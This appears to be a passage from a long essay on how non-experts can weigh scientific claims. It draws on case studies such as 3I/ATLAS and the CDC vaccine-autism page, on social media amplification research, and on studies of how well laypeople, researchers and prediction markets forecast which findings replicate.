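The cause is early luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and others adopt their opinions. Once everyone thinks much the same, their records can no longer be used to tell skill from luck. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and one scientist estimates 70 per cent and another 72. Their predictions would have average squared errors of 0.2100 and 0.2104, and they would need to predict more than 8,000 tosses before that difference stood out clearly from chance.

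Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 tosses before consulting anyone, and less when half of them chose whom to consult at random. Huang doubts that real scientists can often wait, since experiments are expensive and a field may produce few checkable predictions. The model leaves out much of science, including the invention of new hypotheses. A similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gives more hopeful results. Huang's results are a reason for outsiders to be wary of fame that rests on one or two early successes, and a new field may have no successes to count.

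### Interests and bias

An expert's conflicts of interest are often easier to look up than her track record. Goldman thinks a novice should favour an unbiased expert over a biased one if there is no other reason to choose between them. An expert can be biased without lying. For example, a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire depends on her reputation for strong testimony, and this may affect what she sincerely believes.

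In the 1999 cancer-drug figures, 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding were unfavourable, compared with 5 per cent of those with company funding. To see how much funding might matter, suppose for illustration that half the drugs in each group were worth using and no report was unfavourable about a good one. Non-profit reports would then have criticised 76 per cent of the bad drugs, and company reports only 10 per cent. A report without an unfavourable conclusion would raise the probability that a drug was good from 50 to about 81 per cent if a non-profit body had paid for it, but only to about 53 per cent if a company had. Company reports would deserve more trust than this if companies had picked better drugs to study.

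Conflicts of interest are harder to weigh when both sides have them. Levy points out that many climate scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and that scientists in general want prestige. He thinks the campaigners who deny climate change are under much stronger pressures, but that a novice who is unsure whom to trust would struggle to show this. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers competing with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate their evidence, especially to outsiders, and asking more people in the same field would not reveal the exaggeration.

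### A Harvard astronomer and an interstellar comet

In July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object astronomers had seen arriving from outside the solar system. Later that month Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, and two co-authors posted a preprint on whether it might be alien technology. They noted that its path lay close to the plane in which the planets orbit and would take it fairly near Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They also wrote that it was most likely natural, probably a comet, but many headlines left this out.

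Other astronomers rejected the idea that 3I/ATLAS was artificial. Chris Lintott of Oxford called the idea nonsense and an insult to the people studying the object. Tom Statler, NASA's lead scientist for the solar system's small bodies, said that the object looked and behaved like a comet.

Loeb chaired Harvard's astronomy department for nine years and has published hundreds of papers, so he belongs near the top of Anderson's ranking for astronomy as a whole. But he made his name studying cosmology and black holes, and on comets he ranks below people who have spent their careers observing them. He has published on interstellar objects since 2018, though, so he isn't simply a trespasser.

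His record on such objects gave outsiders little to judge him by. In 2018 he suggested that the first one, 'Oumuamua, might be a sail built by aliens, but it had already left, so nobody could check. In 2023 he linked tiny metal spheres from the Pacific seabed to an interstellar meteor, and other researchers argued that they had more ordinary sources.

Astronomers could check 3I/ATLAS by observing it. In August the James Webb Space Telescope found a cloud of gas around it, mostly carbon dioxide with some water, and the object grew brighter as it approached the Sun. Comets also have gas clouds and brighten as they near the Sun. Loeb continued to list oddities, including the high proportion of carbon dioxide, but astronomers had seen only one interstellar comet before, so nobody knew what was normal for them. People can also find unlikely features in almost any object if they look for them after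 discovering it.

Loeb had a fair complaint about access to data. A NASA spacecraft orbiting Mars had photographed the object in early October, but the agency did not release the images until 19 November, after a government shutdown ended. When it did, officials said the object was a comet. Both sides had interests at stake, since Loeb writes popular books about alien technology and raises private money to search for it, and his critics had reputations to protect. But telescopes around the world were watching the same object, and any team that found real evidence of a spacecraft would have become famous. Levy doubts this kind of argument when overturning a consensus would take years of work by many laboratories, but one clear observation could have overturned this one.

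### An official page on vaccines and autism

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 it rewrote its web page on the subject to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading but added an asterisk, with a note explaining that this was because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

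Medical societies objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, carried out by researchers in seven countries and involving over 5.6 million people, had found no link. The American Medical Association also criticised the change.

Anderson counts official reports by a field's leaders as evidence of a consensus, so her method would normally favour the CDC. But an outsider had good reason to discount this page. The note about the Senate showed that politics had affected the wording. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, then told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, and former CDC officials said that the agency's own scientists had not known about it. The CDC earned its reputation through the people and procedures behind its advice,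 so that reputation was little reason to trust a page that had bypassed them.

A non-specialist could also see a weakness in the new argument. No study can rule out a small effect, so the same reasoning would prevent anyone from saying that any vaccine, food or medicine does not cause autism. Studies can, however, show how large an effect could still be. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were 7 per cent less likely to be diagnosed with autism. The statistical margin ran from 15 per cent less likely to 2 per cent more likely, so any increase in risk was probably small. Children usually receive that vaccine after their first birthday, whereas the CDC's new text was mainly about earlier vaccines. In 2025 a Danish group that included Hviid studied about 1.2 million children and found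 no increase in autism linked to aluminium, an ingredient in several of those earlier vaccines.

Financial interests do not settle the dispute. Kennedy has accused the American Academy of Pediatrics of taking money from vaccine makers, and it does list some among its donors. Kennedy had received fees for referring clients to a law firm that was suing a vaccine maker. A reader who already distrusted one side could easily find a reason to dismiss it. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, criticise Goldman's approach for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased. They summarise evidence that people give weight to a source's past accuracy but more readily accept messages that fit their existing beliefs.

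Opinions from outside the United States were more useful because they came from people who did not answer to Kennedy. In December 2025 the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed the newer research and again found no causal link. It relied on many of the same studies as the American societies, so its agreement added less than a new investigation would have.

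## Why does enthusiastic commentary look like wide support?

Credentials help an outsider choose among specialists, but most commentary on a surprising claim comes from people without credentials in the field. If nearly all of it is enthusiastic, the claim seems to have wide support. That impression can be badly wrong even if every commentator is sincere.

Suppose 1,000 people read about a claim, and 200 of them believe it and 800 doubt it. The believers are keen to share the news and post five times each, while half the doubters post once and the rest post nothing. That makes 1,000 posts for the claim and 400 against, so a fifth of the readers have written 71 per cent of the posts. The platform then shows popular posts to more people. If each favourable post reaches twice as many readers as a doubtful one, favourable posts make up 83 per cent of what people see. Many of these posts repeat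 the same video or preprint, so hundreds of them may rest on one piece of evidence. A reader who sees five favourable posts for every doubtful one may assume that opinion is divided in the same ratio.

Most of the evidence about these steps comes from Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic. Twitter has since changed owners and become X, so the figures describe the platform as it was between 2020 and 2022. Attention there was extremely concentrated. In English-language tweets about Covid-19 from January to June 2020, 0.1 per cent of users received 77 per cent of all retweets, according to *International expert communities on Twitter become more isolated during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Durazzi, Salathé and colleagues, 2020).

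False claims may not always win this competition. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* quotes an influential finding that misinformation spreads "significantly farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth", and attributes this to its novelty. But early work on the pandemic suggested that people retweeted science-based posts more than false ones, though they wrote more false ones. A surprising scientific claim is novel whether or not it is true, so its popularity is poor evidence either way.

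### Papers and tweets about Covid-19

Efstratiou and colleagues (2024), in *Here's Your Evidence*, measured how far opinion on Twitter departed from the research people were tweeting about. They collected about 25,300 Covid-19 preprints released on medRxiv and bioRxiv by 4 November 2022, and 1.24 million tweets from 346,000 users who had shared or discussed these papers. About 71 per cent of the tweets were retweets.

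To estimate scientific consensus, the researchers chose four topics that dominated the discussion and randomly selected 200 preprints on each. Two of the researchers read the abstracts and marked each paper as supporting or opposing official guidance, such as advice to get vaccinated. They excluded the 14 to 29 per cent of papers whose position was unclear.

They also sorted the users into "conformists", who followed official guidance, and "contrarians", who opposed it. They classified 200 users by hand from their tweets, then trained a neural network to classify the rest from who retweeted whom, since people mostly retweet posts they agree with. On users it had not been trained on, the network matched the human labels 98 per cent of the time. Contrarians made up 29 per cent of all users.

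| Topic | Preprints against official guidance | Tweets by contrarians | Over-representation | Share of the 20 most-tweeted preprints that went against guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 10.8 times | 50.0% |
| Masks, lockdowns and other measures | 6.5% | 21.7% | 3.3 times | 31.3% |
| Dangers of the disease | 5.8% | 29.6% | 5.1 times | 27.8% |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 2.2 times | 68.4% |

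Tweets about vaccine papers were split nearly evenly, although about 96 per cent of the papers that took a side supported vaccination. The gap remained when the researchers counted only preprints that later passed peer review.

Contrarians were 45.9 per cent of the people tweeting about vaccine papers and wrote 45.4 per cent of the tweets, so on average they tweeted about as often as everyone else. They were over-represented because so many of them tweeted about that topic. Drug treatments were the only topic on which they wrote noticeably more tweets each.

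The 20 most popular preprints also received much of the attention, with between 33 and 73 per cent of all mentions depending on the topic. Outside the top 20, papers that went against guidance still tended to attract more tweets. If you picked one paper from each side at random, the one against guidance would have more mentions 68.5 per cent of the time. The study's summary misstates this as "69% more likely" to get more mentions. How often other scientists cited a paper made no clear difference to how often people tweeted about it.

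New accounts added to the volume. More contrarians than conformists joined Twitter from the end of 2020, and the largest three-day rise in new contrarian accounts came on 25–27 April 2022. Elon Musk's agreement to buy Twitter on 25 April may have drawn in some of them. The new accounts mostly amplified contrarians who were already prominent, and Efstratiou and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had coordinated these accounts.

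The tweet figures count everything contrarians posted about a topic, including tweets about papers that supported official guidance, so they show which side readers would mostly have seen, not how many people had misread the research. The count of abstracts is only a rough guide to what scientists thought, because a weak paper counts as much as a strong one. Some early papers in favour of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine agreed with US policy when they appeared, but the researchers classified them by later guidance, which probably made the scientific literature look more divided than it was.

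Most of the contrarians were also opposing a consensus, whereas people excited about a new material or a sign of alien life are usually promoting a claim. Drug treatments are the closest match, since many contrarians on that topic were enthusiasts for hydroxychloroquine. The gap was smallest there, but contrarians' share of the tweets was still about twice their share of the papers.

### How experts gained and lost an audience

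Specialists gained attention on Twitter early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Gligorić, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and Authorities Receive Disproportionate Attention on Twitter During the COVID-19 Crisis*, followed 14,200 accounts from January to May 2020 and compared each week with early January. At their peak, science accounts posted 89 per cent more tweets and received 281 per cent more retweets and likes. Health accounts posted 175 per cent more and received 319 per cent more. But by the end of May, tweets from both groups were drawing about as many reactions each as they had before the pandemic, while politicians and their supporters kept much of their gain.

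The fall may have been steeper. The researchers chose accounts that had posted a popular tweet about Covid-19 in one week of May, so they would have missed any scientist whose audience had already left.

Durazzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 350 million tweets by 26 million users. They grouped people by who retweeted whom and labelled two large groups "international expert" because they included many scientists and had members in many countries. Until early March 2020, these groups received more retweets per user than any other kind. By April, political groups were getting about three times as many. People outside the expert groups retweeted them less and less after mid-February, and the experts retweeted one another less too.

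The label "expert" is loose, since the expert groups also included news agencies and the World Health Organization. The two teams shared two members and studied the same platform, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams, but both found that scientists became less prominent as the subject became political. The number of people discussing Covid-19 doubled between early February and late March, which means many of them joined just as specialists were becoming harder to come across.

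### Four posts from one source

The number of posts can mislead readers only if it sways them. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, tested whether it does on 78 American adults. Each participant rated 60 claims from 0 to 100, then read four invented social-media posts about each claim and rated it again. Every post shared a report from a university or news organisation and explained why it was convincing. On some claims the four posters agreed and cited four different sources, on others they agreed but cited the same source, and on the rest they split two against two.

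All but three participants moved further when the four agreed than when they were split, typically by 23 points. Whether the four shared one source or each had a separate one made a median difference of only 2 points. About 22 per cent of participants gave reliably more weight to separate sources, 8 per cent gave more weight to a shared source, and the rest made no clear distinction.

Counting the shared source four times has some justification because, as Coady argued, a follower's trust can itself be evidence. But the posters were strangers, and nothing suggested they could tell a good study from a bad one. Carelessness can't explain the result either, because the researchers had excluded people who often misjudged which side a post was on. Participants could also see exactly where each opinion came from, which readers of a real feed often can't.

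The number of people agreeing mattered most for claims that somebody could check. The researchers estimated that agreement added about 28 points for facts an expert could confirm, such as the discovery of a new jellyfish, and about 14 for open questions such as economic forecasts. Most scientific announcements are claims an expert could confirm.

### When looking it up makes things worse

A sceptical reader might search for the claim instead of trusting the posts. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news stories with and without searching online. Six professional fact-checkers decided which stories were true. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated a story true when asked to search.

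| Experiment | False or misleading stories | True stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Separate groups, new stories | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new stories | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, Covid-19 stories, June 2020 | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, searches recorded, 2021 | +10.7 | +15 |

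In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. In the first, the share who believed them rose from roughly 30 to 36 per cent. In the second, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called a story false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

However, searching often made people more likely to believe true stories as well. In the two experiments that compared separate groups, belief in true stories rose at least as much as belief in false ones, so searchers were no worse at telling the two apart. In the other three, people judged the same story before and after searching, and they became worse at telling true from false. Those three had no comparison group that judged a story twice without searching, so part of the change may come from being asked again.

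In the fifth experiment, which recorded Google's results, 38 per cent of people who looked up false stories saw at least one unreliable site in the top ten, compared with 15 per cent for true stories. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false story, 77 per cent of searches returned an unreliable site, against 21 per cent of other searches. One false story warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable results 63 per cent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did.

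Aslett and colleagues did not tell people what to type, so people who are easily taken in may also choose worse search terms. The percentages may also be different now, because Google has changed its results pages since 2021, notably by adding AI-written summaries. But the explanation makes sense for new science, where the people making a claim usually invent its name. A reader who searched for "LK-99" in the first few days would mostly have found people already talking about it. Searching instead for earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity would have turned up a history of failures.

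### Are confident opponents of consensus overconfident?

In 2022 Nick Light and four colleagues asked people about eight subjects, including vaccines, genetically modified food, nuclear power and homeopathy. The further people's views were from the scientific consensus, the higher they rated their own knowledge and the lower they scored on factual questions, according to Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds*. The pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the big bang. Light suggested that people may think less about how much they know when their political or religious group already has a strong view.

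Later work has partly supported this. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, found that people with more extreme attitudes are confident even when their knowledge does not justify it. *Overconfidence in ability to discern cancer misinformation*, a 2025 study that extends earlier work on political news to health, gives reasons to expect a weaker effect for health news, because its headlines can seem more technical than political ones and may make people less sure of themselves.

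McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues published the most direct challenge, *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, in October 2026. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the supposed tendency of people with little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. Many studies measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's test score from their rating of their own knowledge, which can make the effect appear when it isn't there. If everyone rates their knowledge at 7 out of 10, whatever they know, the worst scorers will look the most overconfident. Something very similar happened in a 2021 survey of hospital visitors.

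McIntosh and colleagues avoided the problem by asking 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and how confident they were in each answer. People who were more sceptical about Covid-19 and its vaccines knew less, but they were also slightly less confident in their answers.

They list Light's paper among those that used the faulty measure. But subtraction can't explain all of its results, because Light and his colleagues also found that the self-ratings themselves rose with opposition. Both studies may be right, since Light's claim is about the most extreme opponents and only 21 of the 537 British participants were on the sceptical side of the scale. Someone can also feel they understand vaccines well and still hesitate over a question about antibiotics.

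An outsider shouldn't assume that a confident dissenter is ignorant, or that a confident tone is a sign of knowledge. As a useful check, Light and his colleagues suggest that readers compare the subject with one they know well from a job or hobby, and think about how long that one took to learn (Brown University, 2022).

### What enthusiasts contribute

Non-expert commentary can still be useful. Enthusiasts are often the first to bring a claim to wide notice, which gives specialists a reason to respond sooner. Experts sometimes need news quickly too. In early 2020, journals were too slow to be useful, and Durazzi and colleagues describe Twitter as the main source of news for expert groups and medical staff.

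Enthusiasts also share links, so readers can go straight to the paper. Efstratiou and colleagues studied tweets about 12 preprints and concluded that misrepresentation was not the norm, although it could spread widely. In one case, a science journalist drew alarming conclusions from a laboratory study suggesting that new variants might escape vaccines. One of the study's authors replied that the study had tested an artificial virus outside the body and did not measure how well vaccines protected people. People following the conversation got an expert's reaction without waiting for a newspaper to ask for one.

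Some enthusiasts also run tests. Amateurs tried the LK-99 recipe in public, and the former physicist VanGennep made graphite and iron filings float as LK-99 had. An amateur's failure to make a material proves little, but a demonstration like VanGennep's removes a reason to believe the claim.

### What to look for in a non-expert's post

The same 12 preprints suggest which posts are worth reading. The researchers sorted users by opinion, not expertise, so scientists may have written some of the better posts. An outsider could have used those posts regardless of who wrote them.

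The most useful posts contained details that a reader could check. An early French study reported that hydroxychloroquine worked against Covid-19, and Donald Trump cited it. Critics on Twitter pointed out problems that anyone could look for in the paper. The study was small, and the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments at random and had disregarded patients who died or went into intensive care. When a later trial found no significant benefit from the drug, one account, apparently automated, wrote a third of all the posts about the trial. The most common complaint in those posts was that the Minnesota Chinese Chamber of Commerce had paid the researchers to discredit the drug. Readers could confirm that the chamber had helped to fund the trial, but not that it had paid for a particular result, and the researchers stated that the funders had played no part in the research.

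It also helps to compare a post with the abstract it links to, which takes a minute or two and no expertise. Four preprints reported that vaccines protected less well against new variants. Contrarians shared them as evidence that vaccines didn't work, although all four found some benefit and supported continued vaccination.

Stated uncertainty is useful if it tells readers something about the odds. In spring 2020, some people who shared promising results on hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 also asked for larger trials. Readers who took that caveat seriously would have waited. The drug did not help, and the US regulator withdrew its emergency authorisation that June. A writer who gives a rough probability, or says what result would change their mind, is much more helpful than one who writes "huge if true".

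A post that names a specialist and links to what they said lets the reader check the original, although it adds no second opinion.

Finally, a reader can look through someone's earlier posts. Some supporters of vaccination also shared findings awkward for their side, such as a report on six vaccinated people who had caught the Delta variant. Their support carries more weight because they were willing to share bad news.

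## Do experts predict better than outsiders?

Specialists' opinions deserve more weight than enthusiasts' only if specialists are right more often. Social scientists have a good way to test this because, over the past decade, teams of researchers have repeated dozens of published experiments and asked people to predict, before the results came in, which findings would hold up. They can then check the predictions against the results, which isn't possible for a week-old claim about a new material.

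In most of these projects, a replication counts as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original, with a P value below 0.05. The P value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Forecasters usually give a probability of success, and the researchers count anything above 50 per cent as a prediction that the finding will replicate.

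The percentage of correct forecasts means little without a baseline. If two-thirds of the findings in a set replicate, someone who has read none of them can be right 67 per cent of the time by always predicting replication. Always predicting failure works equally well if only a third replicate. Forecasters have shown skill only if they are right more often than the better of these two strategies.

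### What laypeople can guess

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, tested 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. The participants were first-year psychology students in Amsterdam and people recruited through social media and a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read short descriptions of 27 well-known findings and predicted whether each would replicate. The 123 people who saw only the descriptions were right 59 per cent of the time. The other 110 also saw a briefly explained Bayes factor (a kind of likelihood ratio) showing how strong the original evidence was, and they were right 67 per cent of the time.

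So ordinary intuition helps a little in predicting social science findings. This is less surprising than it would be in chemistry, because everybody has some experience of how people behave.

The results were worse in a later test, *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022). Laypeople gave 4,458 estimates of how likely published studies were to replicate, and only 13 per cent of the estimates were below 50 per cent. The average estimate for every study was above 50 per cent, so the group in effect predicted that all of them would replicate, but about 40 per cent did. Predicting that every study would fail to replicate would have been right about 60 per cent of the time.

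Averaging opinions normally helps. If five people are each right 59 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right about 67 per cent of the time. But nearly all of these participants trusted published research too much, so their mistakes were not independent.

### Researchers betting on each other's results

Several projects set up prediction markets to test whether researchers could predict which findings would replicate. The traders ranged from graduate students to professors. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, covering 103 findings. The final market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73 per cent of the findings, compared with 66 per cent for a survey taken before trading.

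Part of this large lead over the laypeople's 59 per cent comes from the scoring. The laypeople's figure is the share of individual judgements that were right, while a market produces one pooled forecast for each finding.

A simple rule based on P values would also have done as well as the market. Among the 103 findings, 74 per cent of those with an original P value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28 per cent of those with a higher one. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right between 72 and 74 per cent of the time. The rule has a slight advantage because it is being scored on the findings that suggested it. But it requires no knowledge of psychology or economics, and the traders could look up the P values too, so much of their success may have come from those values.

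In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran a market on whether 28 classic findings about social behaviour and decision-making would replicate. Students at the University of Hong Kong carried out the replications, many of them in one-semester courses. The market had two rounds, with 64 traders in the first and 50 in the second. Each trader received the equivalent of $50 to bet with over two weeks and could read the original articles and the replication plans. Market prices correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes (64 per cent). Sixteen of the findings replicated, so predicting success every time would have been right 16 times. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one. Forecasts may still help to decide which studies to repeat, an approach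 Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*.

Researchers have also done badly. In one project they predicted the results of 22 tests of whether an established theory would apply in a new setting, and both the surveys and the markets were right only half the time. In another, cancer researchers predicted whether five experiments on mice would replicate, and they were right in 30 per cent of cases. None of the five replicated, so predicting failure for all of them would have given a perfect score. The researchers had published on similar topics and had written about 90 papers each on average, which puts them on at least the sixth step of Anderson's eight-step ranking of expertise. Five experiments are too few to show how well cancer researchers usually predict replication, but they show that people close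 to a subject can be too optimistic about its findings.

### Beginners against experienced researchers

Marcoci and colleagues (2025) directly compared beginners with more experienced forecasters in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They took 100 claims from preprints posted in the first months of the pandemic. Replication teams then tested 35 of the claims, 29 of them with enough data to count. The 88 "beginners" were undergraduates at an American university, and most of the 98 "experienced" participants were graduate students or early-career researchers. Each person read the paper and privately estimated the chance that its claim would replicate, then saw the estimates and reasons of others in a small group, discussed them and privately revised their own estimate.

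Marcoci and colleagues expected experienced participants to predict replication better than beginners, but concluded that there was no good evidence of a difference. After discussion, beginners were right about 69 per cent of the claims and experienced participants about 61 per cent. This does not show that inexperience helps, because both scores were close to the 66 per cent that anyone would have got by predicting that all 29 claims would replicate, as 19 did. The order also changed with the scoring. When the researchers pooled each small group's estimates, experienced groups were right 69 per cent of the time before discussion and beginner groups 59 per cent. After discussion, experienced groups were right 64 per cent of the time and beginner groups 66 per cent.

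"Experienced" meant skilled at judging research. These participants had taken more statistics courses than the beginners, had published eight papers on average, and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a research methods quiz, compared with the beginners' 6.6. But the claims covered subjects such as Italians' sense of humour during lockdown and the severity of Covid-19 among older Mexicans, and the researchers doubted that anyone was an expert on all of them. The study therefore mostly compared novices who had training in methods with novices who didn't. It doesn't show whether an epidemiologist would judge a claim about epidemiology better than a student would.

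A separate team ran a prediction market and a survey on the same 29 claims. It set the opening prices from the original P values alone, and these prices correctly predicted the outcome for 76 per cent of the claims. The closing prices were right for 69 per cent. The difference is two claims and could be chance, but the traders did not improve on the P values.

The table puts these results together. The third column is also the score that someone would get by always saying yes.

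| Forecasters | Average forecast | Share that replicated | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople, 2022 test | 69% | 40% | 40% |
| Researchers' market, 28 classic findings | 70% | 57% | 64% |
| Researchers' survey, same findings | 65% | 57% | 64% |
| Beginners, 29 Covid-19 claims | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Experienced participants, same claims | 65% | 66% | 61% |
| Prediction market, same claims | 62% | 66% | 69% |
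| Survey, same claims | 65% | 66% | 72% |
| P values alone, same claims | 60% | 66% | 76% |

In all three tests, people expected between 62 and 70 per cent of findings to replicate, but the true share ranged from 40 to 66 per cent. The forecasters of the Covid-19 claims look well calibrated, but perhaps only because an unusually large share of those claims replicated. Prices in the earlier researchers' markets were also too optimistic, by 14 percentage points on average. An outsider who asks researchers whether a published finding in their field will replicate should probably assume the chance is a little lower than they say.

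### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), paid for by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Starting in 2019, 865 researchers drew claims from 3,900 social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The main results came out in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports replication attempts on 164 of the papers, of which 49 per cent succeeded by the usual standard. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original papers.

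Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen standards for replication, including the usual one. The success rate ranged from 29 per cent, when they asked whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, to 75 per cent, when they combined the old and new data and asked whether an effect remained. Combining the data is generous, because the original data already favoured the claim. Someone who predicted that half of the papers would replicate could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on the standard.

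Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, collected human forecasts on 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys with rewards for accuracy and then prediction markets, while repliCATS used discussion groups like those in the Covid-19 study. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked the forecasts against 37 replications in several ways. The median score was 73 per cent for Replication Markets (range 68 to 76) and 68 per cent for repliCATS (range 59 to 78).

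The public mostly heard the higher numbers. The Center for Open Science's press release, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gave success rates of 76 and 78 per cent "by best performing metric". It credited the higher figure to Replication Markets, but the abstract by Mody and colleagues credits it to repliCATS. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts had guessed correctly about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications, but the abstract reports only 37. With 37 tests, a method with a true accuracy of 73 per cent could easily score anywhere from about 60 to 87 per cent, so the data can't show which method was better.

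Mody and colleagues also report how often the forecasters rated a paper that replicated above one that didn't, a measure that doesn't depend on where forecasters draw the line between yes and no. Both methods ranked the pair correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The forecasters showed real skill, and 76 per cent is probably the best single estimate of how well people with research training can judge social science papers.

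It is also less than some had hoped. Charles Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, wrote that 80 to 90 per cent should be possible, partly because earlier markets had been one-off events in which traders got no feedback.

Computers have not predicted replication better than people. SCORE's three automated systems were not consistently effective. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public contest, which it scored by the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. After the second round, the Center said that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a real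 solution. Human traders in the 2026 market on 28 classic findings scored 0.22, though the contest used different findings.

### Bets on hantavirus, the climate and quantum computers

Replication tests mostly compare people with and without research training. Prediction markets open to anyone allow a rougher comparison between participants and specialists in the subject. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, from June 2026, compared prices on several markets with specialists' opinions.

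In early May 2026 health officials reported an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. The strain was Andes virus, the only hantavirus that can pass between people, and only through close and prolonged contact. Traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 at 19 per cent. By the beginning of June the price had fallen to 5 per cent, after traders had exchanged about $14 million in shares. On Kalshi, the chance that WHO would declare a public health emergency of international concern, a lower bar, was 7 per cent.

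Specialists had been calmer from the start. WHO (2026) assessed the risk to the public as low on 7 May, when it knew of eight cases. Vaithi Arumugaswami, who studies infectious diseases at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought the bets were some indication of how the public felt.

The outbreak ended on 2 July, when the last person in quarantine tested negative and went home. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) lists 13 cases and three deaths, with no new cases after 25 May. By the end of the outbreak, 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine after a search across 33 countries and territories, according to WHO. Polymarket's question covered all of 2026, but the outbreak that prompted it was over in two months.

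The specialists were right, but this is weaker evidence against the traders than it seems. The market's 19 per cent forecast gave an 81 per cent probability to what actually happened. A specialist who had said 1 per cent would have given it 99 per cent, so the outcome would favour that specialist by a ratio of only about 1.2. It would take about 15 such outbreaks, all ending without a pandemic, to favour the specialist by 20 to 1. Few specialists give a number, which makes them harder to score than a market.

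The price of 5 per cent in June also needs careful reading, because a small percentage on a long-running market may simply mean "almost certainly not". A trader certain there would be no pandemic could pay 95 cents for a share that would return a dollar at the end of the year. That is a profit of about 5 per cent for locking up the money for seven months and trusting the site to judge the question correctly, so traders had little reason to push the price lower.

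Traders and specialists made similar climate forecasts. Traders on Polymarket gave 2026 a 34 per cent chance of being the hottest year on record and a 60 per cent chance of being the second hottest, and those on Kalshi gave it a 32 per cent chance of being the hottest. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research organisation Berkeley Earth, put the two chances at 28 and 67 per cent, and called some of the bets reasonable. Temperature data arrive throughout the year and anyone can look them up, so traders could base their bets on more than enthusiasm. They may also have been copying the specialists, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

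The quantum question was whether someone would use a quantum computer to work out the private key to an existing Bitcoin address. Traders on Polymarket put the chance at 3 per cent by the end of 2026 and 16 per cent by the end of 2027. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought those timeframes were probably too optimistic, but added that some specialists considered it possible within a few years. Chloe Martindale of the University of Bristol said the necessary breakthrough could come in 2026 or "in 30 years". An outsider could hardly say that the market was out of line with expert opinion, because the experts' views varied so widely.

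Across the three questions, the traders differed most from the specialists when the news was frightening and new, and least when public data arrived steadily. LK-99 was the same kind of case as hantavirus. Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets at the University of South Florida, warns that a price may reflect short-term feeling or the contract's wording. Such bets are becoming more common, and by November 2026 Polymarket and Kalshi were also taking bets on measles, as The Guardian's *Health is wealth?* (2026) reported.

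### From psychology to physics

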